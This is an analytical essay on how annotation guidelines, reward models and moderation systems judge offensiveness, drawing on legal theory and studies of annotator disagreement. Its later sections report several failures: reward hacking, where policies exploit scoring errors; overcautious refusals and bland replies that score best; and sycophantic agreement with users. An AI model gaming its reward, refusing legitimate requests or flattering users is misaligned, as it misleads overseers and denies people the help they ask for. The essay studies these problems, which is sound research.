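Ronald Dworkin objected in 1967 that the law also contains principles, which guide judges when the rules don't settle a case. His best-known example was Riggs v. Palmer, an 1889 New York case in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statutes on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin thought that rules apply in an all-or-nothing way, whereas principles have weight that judges must balance.

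Dworkin illustrated the ambiguity of "discretion" with a sergeant choosing men for a patrol. If a lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men, the sergeant must use judgement, but he can choose wrongly. If the order is to take any five men, he can't choose wrongly. Dworkin thought judges in hard cases are like the sergeant who must find the most experienced men.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) applies this debate to annotation. If annotators disagree about the catering joke, Hart's account suggests that the developer left the question open and that neither side has made a mistake. On Dworkin's account, the purpose of the guidelines and the principles behind them may support one answer better than the other. His view suits annotators whose job, in Coyne's terms, is to extend the developer's judgement, because they can get the developer's policy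 wrong. It is hard to apply to Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers, who mostly had to decide for themselves what was harmful. Dworkin also imagined a judge who knew all of the law and had time to think, whereas an annotator with a page of instructions and two minutes has much less to reason from.

### What companies tell annotators

Real guidelines combine rules and standards. AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, tests whether chatbots give hazardous replies. Its automatic evaluators learn partly from human annotators, and *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the definitions that these annotators apply. In the section on sexual content, a reply may give information about sex, encourage consensual sex acts or describe them clinically, but it may not contain pornography or engage the user in erotic chat. The paper doesn't define pornography, so annotators have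 to apply that part as a standard, using their own judgement.

Unlike the Miller test, AILuminate's section on sexual content doesn't mention an average person, a community or serious value. An explicit scene from a literary novel would be lawful under Miller, but an annotator could still reject it as pornography. AILuminate has an exception for stories, but the paper describes it as covering what characters may say, so it is unclear whether it would cover the scene. Developers instead deal with context one product at a time. Sexual content is a "contextual" hazard, so a company can leave the category out when testing a chatbot for adults and include it for one aimed at children. The benchmark treats all places alike, and MLCommons gives the same one-line definition of unacceptable sexual content on its page for the French version.

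Under the section on hate, a reply may not demean or dehumanise people for their "sensitive, personal characteristics". Profession, politics and criminal record don't count, so a vicious joke about lawyers passes. The definition doesn't list the characteristics that do count, so annotators would have to decide whether weight is one of them. The history teacher's handout should pass because there is an exception for education, but the exception requires victims to be portrayed in a "respectful and sensitive" way, which is another standard.

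Ghosh and colleagues also tell annotators to follow the policy whatever their own beliefs, assume benign intent when a reply is ambiguous, and flag truly borderline replies for further review.

Companies rarely publish the guidelines they use in training, but journalists have obtained some. Fortune (2023) quotes instructions for ChatGPT from July 2022 to refuse requests for content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate based on a protected characteristic". On "culture war" topics, the instructions allowed ChatGPT to argue for using more fossil fuels, but for genocide it could only describe arguments made by historical people and movements.

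Surge AI, a company that hires annotators for AI developers, had a guideline on almost the same subject as the toasts. Futurism describes a leaked document under which a chatbot asked for "a good joke about gay people" should supply one that isn't insulting and doesn't put gay people at risk of harm, but should refuse to write an essay accusing all gay people of pushing an agenda. The guideline allows the topic but leaves the annotator to decide what counts as insulting. Surge said the document was several years old and only for internal research, though it had last been updated in July 2024.

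A long rulebook can also prescribe the wrong answer. In 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the rules classed a statement that Black people are less intelligent than white people as acceptable output. Most annotators told to reject gratuitously offensive replies would surely have rejected that one. But because Meta had written its answer down, outsiders could object to it once the document leaked. They would have found it much harder to identify the same judgement in a reward model's scores.

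### Inviting opinions or imposing one

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ask dataset creators to choose between descriptive and prescriptive guidelines. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own views, and the labels work like a survey. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one view that the creator has written down, and the labels can train a model to apply that view consistently.

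If a dataset's creator asks annotators for their opinions, disagreement may be a finding, although it can be hard to tell from carelessness. If the creator asks them to apply a policy, disagreement shows that someone misread the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset creators had done neither properly, so their datasets could not be used to study the range of opinion or to train a model on a consistent policy.

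To test the difference, they had 60 annotators, in three groups of 20, label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed, along with Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Question and instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
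| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The group that gave personal views agreed 74% of the time, but it would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, because roughly four in five of its labels were the same.

Annotators given the short definition were told to apply its criteria, but they agreed with each other no more than annotators who gave their own opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with a short definition fell back on their own views. A developer whose policy is a single sentence about offensiveness is therefore probably collecting annotators' personal opinions.

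Detailed guidelines did produce agreement, but that doesn't make the labels accurate, since twenty people who faithfully applied Meta's rule would also have agreed. The experiment used one set of detailed guidelines and one set of posts, so it doesn't show how much detail a developer needs. Röttger and colleagues accept that no guideline can cover every case and that people's biases persist even in the cases it covers. Opinion surveys are also hard to run, because finding out how a population divides over one text can take dozens or hundreds of people. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected ratings from 641 annotators but covered only 15 texts.

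### Is the feature present, or is the rule broken?

A developer with a clear rule could ask annotators separate questions about whether a joke mentions weight, religion and so on, instead of asking whether it breaks the rule. A program could then reject any joke that gets a yes, and the result should be the same.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that it isn't. They invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in flats and a policy for comments in an online forum. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal or obscene language in a comment. For each code they used 2,000 images or comments. Twenty people who hadn't seen the code said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any yes as a violation. Another twenty read the code, said whether the item violated it, and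 then ticked the features that justified their answer.

Labels from people who only looked for features yielded more violations under all four codes. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments. The effect was therefore weakest for text, which is the closest of the four to a chatbot's replies.

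Missing context might explain the gap, since a skirt can look short for an office but not for a party. The researchers therefore told another group of people identifying features about the setting, for instance that they were assessing whether a comment was respectful. The difference remained, and for comments the share of items with a significant difference rose to about 10%. Errors could also inflate the count of violations, because a mistaken yes on any one feature is enough. If people wrongly reported each feature 5% of the time, about 14% of items that broke no rule would be counted as violations. But when people who knew the code assessed the features before giving a verdict, their verdicts didn't change significantly, so accumulated error is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

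Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation because wrongly finding one could harm someone, whereas misdescribing a photograph is merely a mistake. Under all four codes, models trained on the feature-based labels found more violations than people did when judging directly. For comments, training on direct verdicts instead raised a model's accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model raised it by 2.1%, although these results varied a good deal between training runs.

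This experiment differs from the one by Röttger and colleagues. Balagopalan and colleagues regard both of Röttger's approaches as fact-finding, because asking whether a post is hate speech is different from asking whether its author has broken a forum's rules. Their result also suggests that a rubric that asks judges to tick off features may produce harsher scores than the same judges' overall verdicts, even if every criterion is sound. It doesn't follow that the lenient verdicts are right, a question Balagopalan and colleagues leave open.

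### How much discretion, and how people use it

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure annotators' discretion directly. They start with a list of principles and ask which of two replies each principle favours, if either. There are three possible results:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a reply, and none favours the other. The annotator has no legitimate discretion.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different replies. The annotator has to decide which matters more.
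- Indifference: no principle favours either reply. The annotator can choose freely, and the principles can't explain her choice.

If the principles are "be funny" and "don't be cruel", a toast that is both funnier and kinder than another wins by consensus, but the principles conflict if it is funnier and crueller.

The researchers call a choice against the consensus arbitrary, and measure how often it happens:

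arbitrariness = choices against the consensus ÷ all choices made where there was a consensus

When two principles conflict, they calculate how often an annotator sides with one over the other. They then give each principle a priority weight, using the same sigmoid function as the Bradley–Terry model. If an annotator sides with kindness over humour in 73 of 100 conflicts, the weight for kindness is about 1 higher than the weight for humour. Finally, they rank each annotator's principles by weight and calculate the share of principle pairs that two annotators rank in opposite orders. This discrepancy is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones and about 50% for unrelated ones.

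Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. They used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI and had GPT-4o decide which reply each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs, and the rest showed consensus or indifference. The table compares human choices with those of reward models and language models. "Llama-3 policy" and "Mistral policy" are language models trained by reinforcement learning with the reward models listed above them.

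| Who chose | Arbitrariness, Anthropic | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy from people, Anthropic | Discrepancy from people, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 policy | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral policy | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
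| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

GPT-4o's tiny arbitrariness figures mean little because GPT-4o also labelled which reply each principle favoured, so the measure mostly compared its judgements with each other. The language models could also decline to choose, and the measure excludes those pairs, whereas people usually had to pick a reply even when they saw little difference.

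"Arbitrary" is also a harsh word for the choices of the Anthropic crowdworkers, who had never seen these 21 principles. A consensus needs only one principle in favour and none against, so a choice that went against one principle could count as arbitrary even if the other twenty were indifferent. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle such as "reject cruelty" favoured. The 28.9% is better read as the share of choices that this list, as GPT-4o applied it, predicts incorrectly. That is still a serious problem for any developer who describes the data as expressing the list.

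When principles conflicted, Anthropic's crowdworkers most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They sided least often with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, as one might expect in data about harmlessness. No principle won every time. The crowdworkers had therefore decided how much weight to give free speech against rejecting cruelty, although nobody had asked them to and the dataset doesn't record what they decided.

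The reward models learned much of this ranking, but the policies trained with them didn't. The Llama-3 policy's ranking was closer to the reverse of the human ranking than to the human ranking, and it was nearly as far from the human ranking before reinforcement learning. Buyl and colleagues conclude that passing human discretion on to a policy is an unsolved problem. Their test may exaggerate the problem, because it measures how policies judge pairs of replies, while training adjusted the replies they write.

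### Telling a judge how to read

Courts limit discretion partly by adopting methods of interpretation. A textualist judge follows the ordinary meaning of a law's words, and a purposivist looks to the law's purpose. Under the rule against mentioning weight, a textualist would accept the catering joke and a purposivist would reject it. Judges also use narrower guides called canons, such as treating anything missing from a law's list as deliberately left out.

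In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods help language models apply a constitution. They turned 56 of the principles in Anthropic's constitution for Claude into rules about a single reply, and asked five open models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about recognising a right to equality and fair treatment, at least one disagreed in more than 85% of them.

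The models usually read rules broadly, following their purpose more than their wording. But most of them read two rules about offensiveness more narrowly: the rule against toxicity, racism and sexism, and the rule against offending non-Western traditions. If a developer replaces human annotators with a model, the model may therefore apply the principle about offence more literally than the one about, say, risks to humanity, without being told to.

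He and colleagues then tested twelve interpretive instructions on the five most disputed rules, giving all five models the same instruction each time. For every rule, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on some rules, but few did so on a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit.

They also tried rewriting the rules. One model judged each conversation twelve times, using a different interpretive method each time, and another model revised the rule to reduce disagreement among the judgements. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all twelve judgements agree, about 0.41 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly. Average entropy for the five revised rules fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10 on 5,000 new conversations.

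The revisions can increase agreement by changing what a rule means. One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Under a literal reading, a bread recipe fails because it doesn't oppose any of them. The revised rule says replies must not "promote or condone" these things, so the recipe passes on any reading. The revision removed the disagreement by requiring less of replies. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, and this change is probably an improvement. But as He and colleagues acknowledge, low entropy shows only that the readings agree, not that they match what the rule's author wanted.

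Another approach is to borrow the rules from legislation. In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) had models criticise and revise their own replies using articles of the French penal code on subjects such as discrimination, violence and fraud. GPT-5 judged 4% to 22% of the resulting replies harmful, depending on the model, compared with 15% to 30% for a version of Constitutional AI. The penal code may not account for all of the difference, because the new method's instructions also told the model to remove anything harmful, even from fiction. A more basic problem with using the approach for offensiveness is that most offensive jokes aren't crimes.

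### Deciding from earlier cases

Annotators could also work from precedents, as common-law judges do. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) proposes a method in which a program finds earlier decisions about similar texts. The annotator marks each decision as a precedent for the new case or as not applicable, and the program derives the result from the precedents she accepts. She decides whether a joke is like one the group has already judged, and doesn't have to decide whether it is offensive.

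Chen and Zhang compared precedents with written guidelines in five groups. Members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and two groups of crowdworkers with particular experiences of toxic content rated posts from 1 to 5. Accuracy was how often their decisions matched those already recorded for their group. In four of the five groups, precedents raised people's accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. When language models made the decisions, accuracy in the same four groups rose by 20.8 to 32.9 points.

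People in those four groups gained only when they had to follow the precedents. Participants also gave a personal verdict after reviewing the fifteen earlier cases, and these verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts based on guidelines. The exception was AmItheAsshole, a Reddit community where people judge one another's conduct. There, binding precedents made no significant difference, while personal verdicts given after reading the cases were 20 points more accurate. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate ambiguity, which leaves less for precedents to settle.

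The test favours precedent to some extent, because it rewards decisions that resemble earlier decisions by the same group. It shows that examples convey a group's habits better than its written rules do, which is an advantage for a developer who wants evidence of a community's view. But if the group used to allow insults about weight, the method will allow them too.

### Reasons, appeals and precedents

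A reward model also works from past decisions, but nobody can see which ones affected a particular score, or argue that an earlier case was different. In Chen and Zhang's method, the annotator at least records which cases she relied on, though not why she thought them similar.

Most annotation leaves even less of a record. AILuminate's annotators must decide whether a reply is unacceptable under any category, but needn't say which. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators generally don't record which guideline they applied to each item. It proposes that they do, and mentions only one earlier project, on detecting antisemitism, that required this. With such a record, a developer could tell whether annotators rejected the birthday joke for mentioning weight or for being stale. The developer still wouldn't know their reasoning, since two people can cite the same guideline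 and interpret it differently.

The Georgia cinema manager convicted for showing *Carnal Knowledge* could appeal to the Supreme Court, but annotation has no real equivalent of an appeal. Developers check labels and correct annotators, and AILuminate sends borderline replies for review, but these checks serve the developer. Neither a user who gets a needless refusal nor the person a joke is about can ask anyone to reconsider the labels behind the model's reply. Buyl and colleagues add that a legal precedent spreads one case at a time, so later courts can correct it, while a deployed model can repeat an annotator's mistake in millions of conversations at once.

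Courts don't always explain their decisions. Jurors don't, and the Supreme Court didn't in the obscenity cases of the Redrup years. Even decades of reasoned opinions and appeals didn't produce a stable definition of obscenity. But Brennan could identify what was wrong with his own tests because he and the other justices had written down how they applied them. He et al. argue that the choice between a rigid rule and a broad standard depends on whether institutions like these exist, because vague wording is less dangerous when somebody can correct a bad reading. A developer who tells annotators to reject anything "gratuitously offensive" and keeps only their choices has a standard as vague as the law's, but no written reasons to help correct bad readings of it.

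## What changes when the score is optimised and norms move on

Suppose a reward model slightly overrates toasts that contain no teasing. If a researcher uses its scores to compare a thousand existing toasts, the few bland ones will rank too high, but the error will do little other damage. But a policy trained on the same scores will write more and more bland toasts, because they earn undeserved points. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

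### How training finds the errors

During training, the policy writes several replies to a prompt and the reward model scores them. If one reply has a feature that the reward model overrates, the algorithm makes replies with that feature more likely. The next batch contains more of them, some with the feature in a stronger form, and the algorithm makes those more likely in turn. Eventually the policy writes text unlike anything the annotators judged, so nothing in the training data corrects the scores.

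*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* has an example with three replies, which can be adapted to the birthday. Assume that each toast has a true acceptability between 0 and 1. A warm, teasing toast has 0.9, a stale one has 0.6, and a string of compliments with no joke has 0.4, since the user asked for something comic. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the acceptability, plus a mistaken bonus of 0.4 for the compliments because they sound harmless. The scores are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

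The starting model rarely writes the compliments. The table shows what an ideal policy would write under strong and weak penalties for drifting from that model.

| | Starting model | Strong penalty (β = 0.1) | Weak penalty (β = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teasing toast | 49% | 78% | 14% |
| Stale toast | 49% | 13% | 0% |
| Compliments | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average score | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Average acceptability | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

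The reward model ranks the two common kinds of toast correctly, so a developer who checked it on the starting model's toasts would find little wrong. Optimising for the score improves the toasts at first, but further optimisation makes them worse than they were at the start, while the score keeps rising.

### How far a score can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model chose the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those choices. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy scores kept climbing, while the gold scores rose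 and then fell.

One of their methods was best-of-n, in which a policy writes n replies and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gain in the gold score followed a simple formula:

gain = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces the second d, so the decline is more gradual. Penalising drift had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

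More data postpones the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but the square root of its logarithm by only about 1.4. How far a policy can safely move also depends on the amount of data, so a developer with few comparisons should stop optimising sooner.

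*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem, with a similar curve, for direct preference optimisation and related methods. Developers can retrain the reward model on new human judgements as the policy changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows the decline, but that each round helps less than the one before.

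Optimising an imperfect score doesn't always make replies worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every reply by the same amount and so still ranks them perfectly. Random errors make optimisation less efficient but don't lower quality. Gao and colleagues show that if these errors are normally distributed and vary as much as the true score, about half of any rise in the proxy score is real. Quality falls only if the errors favour particular kinds of reply.

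Errors in scoring the best replies do the most damage. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a score that ranked only the top 10% of replies correctly soon did almost as well as a perfect one. For offensiveness, this suggests that slightly preferring a bland toast to a witty one matters much more than misranking two crude insults.

These experiments all assume that a true score exists, but there may be no gold score when annotators disagree about what is offensive. A policy might drift towards toasts that please one group and annoy another, and a single gold model would score that change by only one standard.

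A decline is also easier to miss when nobody can check the answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for legal reasoning whose reward rose while its accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers grew longer and contained more citations and legal phrases. The researchers could detect the fall because they had correct answers to compare against, but there is no correct answer to whether a contested joke is offensive.

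### When caution scores best

A policy trained to avoid offence is likely to become bland or refuse too much if annotators penalise an offensive reply more than a useless one. Refusing to write a toast offends almost nobody, so a refusal does well if annotators judge only which reply is less harmful. Comparisons of helpfulness favour writing the toast, because people who want one rarely prefer a refusal. The balance depends on how the developer combines the two kinds of comparison.

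*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) looked for such tendencies in a small open reward model, before and after training on about 160,000 of Anthropic's public comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo tagged the replies for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how each feature affected the score. Before this training, harmless replies scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, other things being equal. Afterwards they scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The trained model also gave higher scores to refusals and lower scores to sexually explicit text.

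Those tendencies are sensible for many requests, but they could lower the score of a frank answer about sexual health. The figures are averages, so they don't show whether the reward model scored such answers differently.

### Scoring every token

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined more directly what reward models favour. They had ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench, score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words, parts of words and symbols from which a language model builds text, and each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

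Two reward models from the same developer scored different words highest, "love" for one and "freedom" for the other. The first ranked "blacks" near the bottom, alongside "Hitler", "murderers" and slurs. The other ranked "homosexuals" second to last, below "jihadists" and most of the code fragments.

A low score isn't necessarily a fault, since a group of people is an odd answer to the question, and "pathologist" also scored near the bottom of the first list. The researchers therefore compared the models with people, using a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. More than 12,000 users had made 1.8 million choices among about 7,500 topics. The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The users ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, and the models ranked it 5,913th. The users weren't a representative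 sample and saw pictures, but the gaps are too large to dismiss easily.

In a search for short strings with extreme scores, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring replies to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question, though each time next to a fragment of code. This suggests that the low scores don't just mark bad answers to "greatest", because some of those words should then score well as answers to "worst". Non-committal or refusing answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both. A policy optimised for these scores would hedge and avoid naming minorities, even in replies that weren't hostile to them.

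Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minorities appear too often in rejected replies, so reward models learn to give the words themselves lower scores. That is plausible, but poor documentation of the training data makes it hard to confirm. They also didn't train policies on the scores. One-word answers are an unusual test, and a reward model might treat "homosexuals" quite differently in a paragraph about the history of marriage law.

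The reward models matched users' rankings more closely for the 100 best-liked topics than for the 100 least-liked, and most placed "The Holocaust" well above last, where users had put it. This weakness may come partly from asking annotators which reply is better, and the researchers suggest that asking which is worse might make scores more sensitive to harm. If the analysis in *Chasing the Tail* is right, accuracy on the worst replies matters less for a policy that already writes acceptable ones, but a developer who uses the score to block harmful text needs it.

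### Values that no annotator supplied

Developers usually build a reward model from a base model, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the choice of base model affects the scores when the human judgements stay the same. They built reward models from Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 2, using identical comparisons and training settings.

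They then compared how the reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends", as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. The Llama version ranked achievement words higher and relationship words lower than the Gemma version did. When the models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons, this gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Closing the gap seemed to take about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built from Qwen, a Chinese family of models, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

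The experiment didn't measure offensiveness, but the researchers also compared ten public reward models on words about moral values, again as answers to positive questions. Models built from Gemma ranked words about care, loyalty and purity higher, while those built from Llama ranked words about fairness and authority higher. Disputes about sexual jokes often concern purity, so two developers who start from different base models could buy the same judgements of such jokes and end up with different scores, for reasons unrelated to the annotators or their guidelines.

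### Reclaimed slurs and jokes about oneself

Mistakes about particular words do more direct harm in moderation, where a system may decide whether a post stays up. Slurs are a hard test because members of the groups they target sometimes use them to express pride or friendship, which linguists call reclaiming a slur.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. They asked 21 members of the targeted communities whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the targeted group and then if the author didn't. The researchers compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective, the toxicity detector that had rated drag queens' playful tweets as highly toxic.

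Perspective mostly scored posts as if their authors were outsiders. For posts containing the anti-Black slur, the average gap between its score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was Black. It never scored these posts below 0.40. It also gave a high score to a post that used a British slang word for cigarettes to describe smoking twenty at once.

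In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) then tested eight systems that use language models, four built for moderation and four general, on the same posts. The systems had to decide whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Their agreement with the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. WildGuard, a moderation model designed mainly for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

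The scores for the anti-Black slur were the worst, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Annotators agreed barely more than chance about which uses of it were reclaimed, so no system could have matched their majority reliably. The annotators had also been told to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. The stronger finding is that some systems, such as WildGuard, barely distinguished between uses.

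Self-directed humour raises the same difficulty, because a reader has to know who is speaking and about whom. *Qualitative analysis*, part of a 2026 student project, includes a post by someone who jokingly insults themselves while taking out their braids. The human annotators recognised the joke, but Claude and xAI's Grok labelled the post offensive. The students chose the posts with the most disagreement, so their examples can't show how common this mistake is. In another example, both models passed an anti-feminist post that several people had found offensive or hateful.

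### Do newer models refuse less?

These studies can't answer that question. Chance and Chang's audit, published in November 2026, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which newer models had already replaced. It also tested labelling rather than refusal. A chatbot might label a joke as offensive and still write one like it on request, or refuse to write a joke that it would label as harmless.

A useful test would give successive models from the same developer the same legitimate requests, such as a comic toast, a lesson on segregationist speeches and a question about sex. It should also include requests that the models should refuse, because otherwise a model that had only become more compliant would appear to have better judgement. It should count evasive replies as well as refusals, because a developer can reduce refusals by training a model to reply with harmless generalities.

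### The community "here and now"

Learned Hand tied obscenity to what a community accepted "here and now", and he expected a jury to decide what that was in each case. A reward model, by contrast, reflects the norms of its training data until somebody retrains it.

Norms can change considerably within a few years. Chance and colleagues recount that casual use of an anti-gay slur seemed acceptable in mainstream American entertainment in the early 2000s, and that campaigning and greater visibility for gay people led the public to reassess it in the mid-2010s. Meanwhile, a slur for women spread into advertising and restaurant names. A classifier trained on labels from 2005 might now be too lenient about the first word and too strict about the second.

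Labels also stay in use for years. Anthropic released its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in 2022, and Revel and colleagues report that people downloaded them about 108,000 times in one month of 2024. Some of those users were presumably studying the data rather than training a chatbot, but anyone who trained on it adopted crowdworkers' judgements that were already more than two years old.

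The history of these slurs shows the direction of change but not how quickly labels go out of date. To measure that, researchers would need to have similar panels judge the same posts several years apart. Testing an old classifier on new posts is easier, but the results are harder to interpret because accuracy could fall when slang or topics change even if people's norms haven't. In the study of reclaimed slurs, Perspective's scores matched annotators' judgements best for the slur that had become most mainstream, but a comparison made at one time can't show whether the ageing of its labels caused the difference.

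Perspective is being retired. Chance and Chang describe it as deprecated and quote its notice about moving on to "new challenges", but they don't give a closing date. Its scores had faults, but the faults were the same from one study to the next, so researchers had a common measure. Once it closes, they won't be able to score new models in the way that earlier studies scored old ones.

Many of its replacements are language models that apply a written policy. This should make it easier to keep up with changing norms, because a platform can rewrite a sentence instead of collecting thousands of new labels. Chance and Chang tested this with ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, by adding a statement to its policy that reclaimed slurs are not a violation. The model's F1 score for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 45 to 64 out of 100. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on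 average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

The researchers attribute the improvement to ShieldGemma flagging less of everything. That seems slightly harsh, since the drop was twice as large for the posts the new sentence was meant to protect, but ShieldGemma clearly also let through more abuse. Adding definitions helped some of the other systems but made Llama 3.1 and one other model worse. Two of the moderation models had no policy the researchers could change this way. Rewriting a policy can therefore change a system's strictness quickly, but is less dependable for teaching it a new distinction.

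Even training a reward model on new human judgements may not fully update it, because a small set of comparisons can leave intact much of what its base model learned from older text.

### Do models change the norms they are judged by?

Moderation can change which uses of a word people see. Chance and colleagues cite reports that Black users of social networks censor themselves to avoid having their posts suppressed, much as Brennan expected national distributors to do. If friendly uses of a slur disappear from public view, outsiders will mostly see hostile ones, and so will researchers collecting posts for the next dataset. The reports support the claim of self-censorship. The rest of the argument is plausible but would need evidence that the mix of public posts had changed, and that people's views had changed with it.

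Chatbots might influence norms too, but the direction isn't obvious. If they give everyone the same cautious jokes, people's ideas of what is acceptable could converge. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, worry about nearly the opposite. They argue that preference training rewards a chatbot for agreeing with its user, so people with very different values each meet little resistance. On that account, a chatbot would agree both with someone who thinks jokes about weight are harmless and with someone who thinks they are cruel.

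Their evidence is a small test of 198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o. Both models tended to move towards the user's view on contested questions and seldom gave a principled reason for changing position. This supports the claim that chatbots accommodate their users, but it doesn't show that the users' norms changed or hardened as a result.

There is somewhat better evidence that models could influence the labels used to train other models. The reward model studied by Revel and colleagues contradicted the recorded human choice in 26% of pairs, which is no worse than the usual rate of disagreement between annotators. But GPT-4 Turbo tended to disagree with the human choices on the same pairs. It agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched people both before and after training, but in only 34% of those where the reward model had matched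 them neither time. Some of the other 66% were ties.

The two models may have been detecting the same careless human choices, in which case using a model as the annotator would improve the data. They may also have applied a similar interpretation of "harmless" that differed from the crowdworkers'. If so, a developer who replaced the crowdworkers with GPT-4 Turbo would train the next reward model on that interpretation, and could mistake the growing agreement between models for a change in what people accept.

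## Alternatives to one pooled score, and the case for keeping it

The argument against giving offensiveness a single pooled score has three premises:

- People who understand the word "offensive" disagree about where it applies, and not merely by mistake.
- A pooled score discards that disagreement.
- The disagreement should affect what the language model does.

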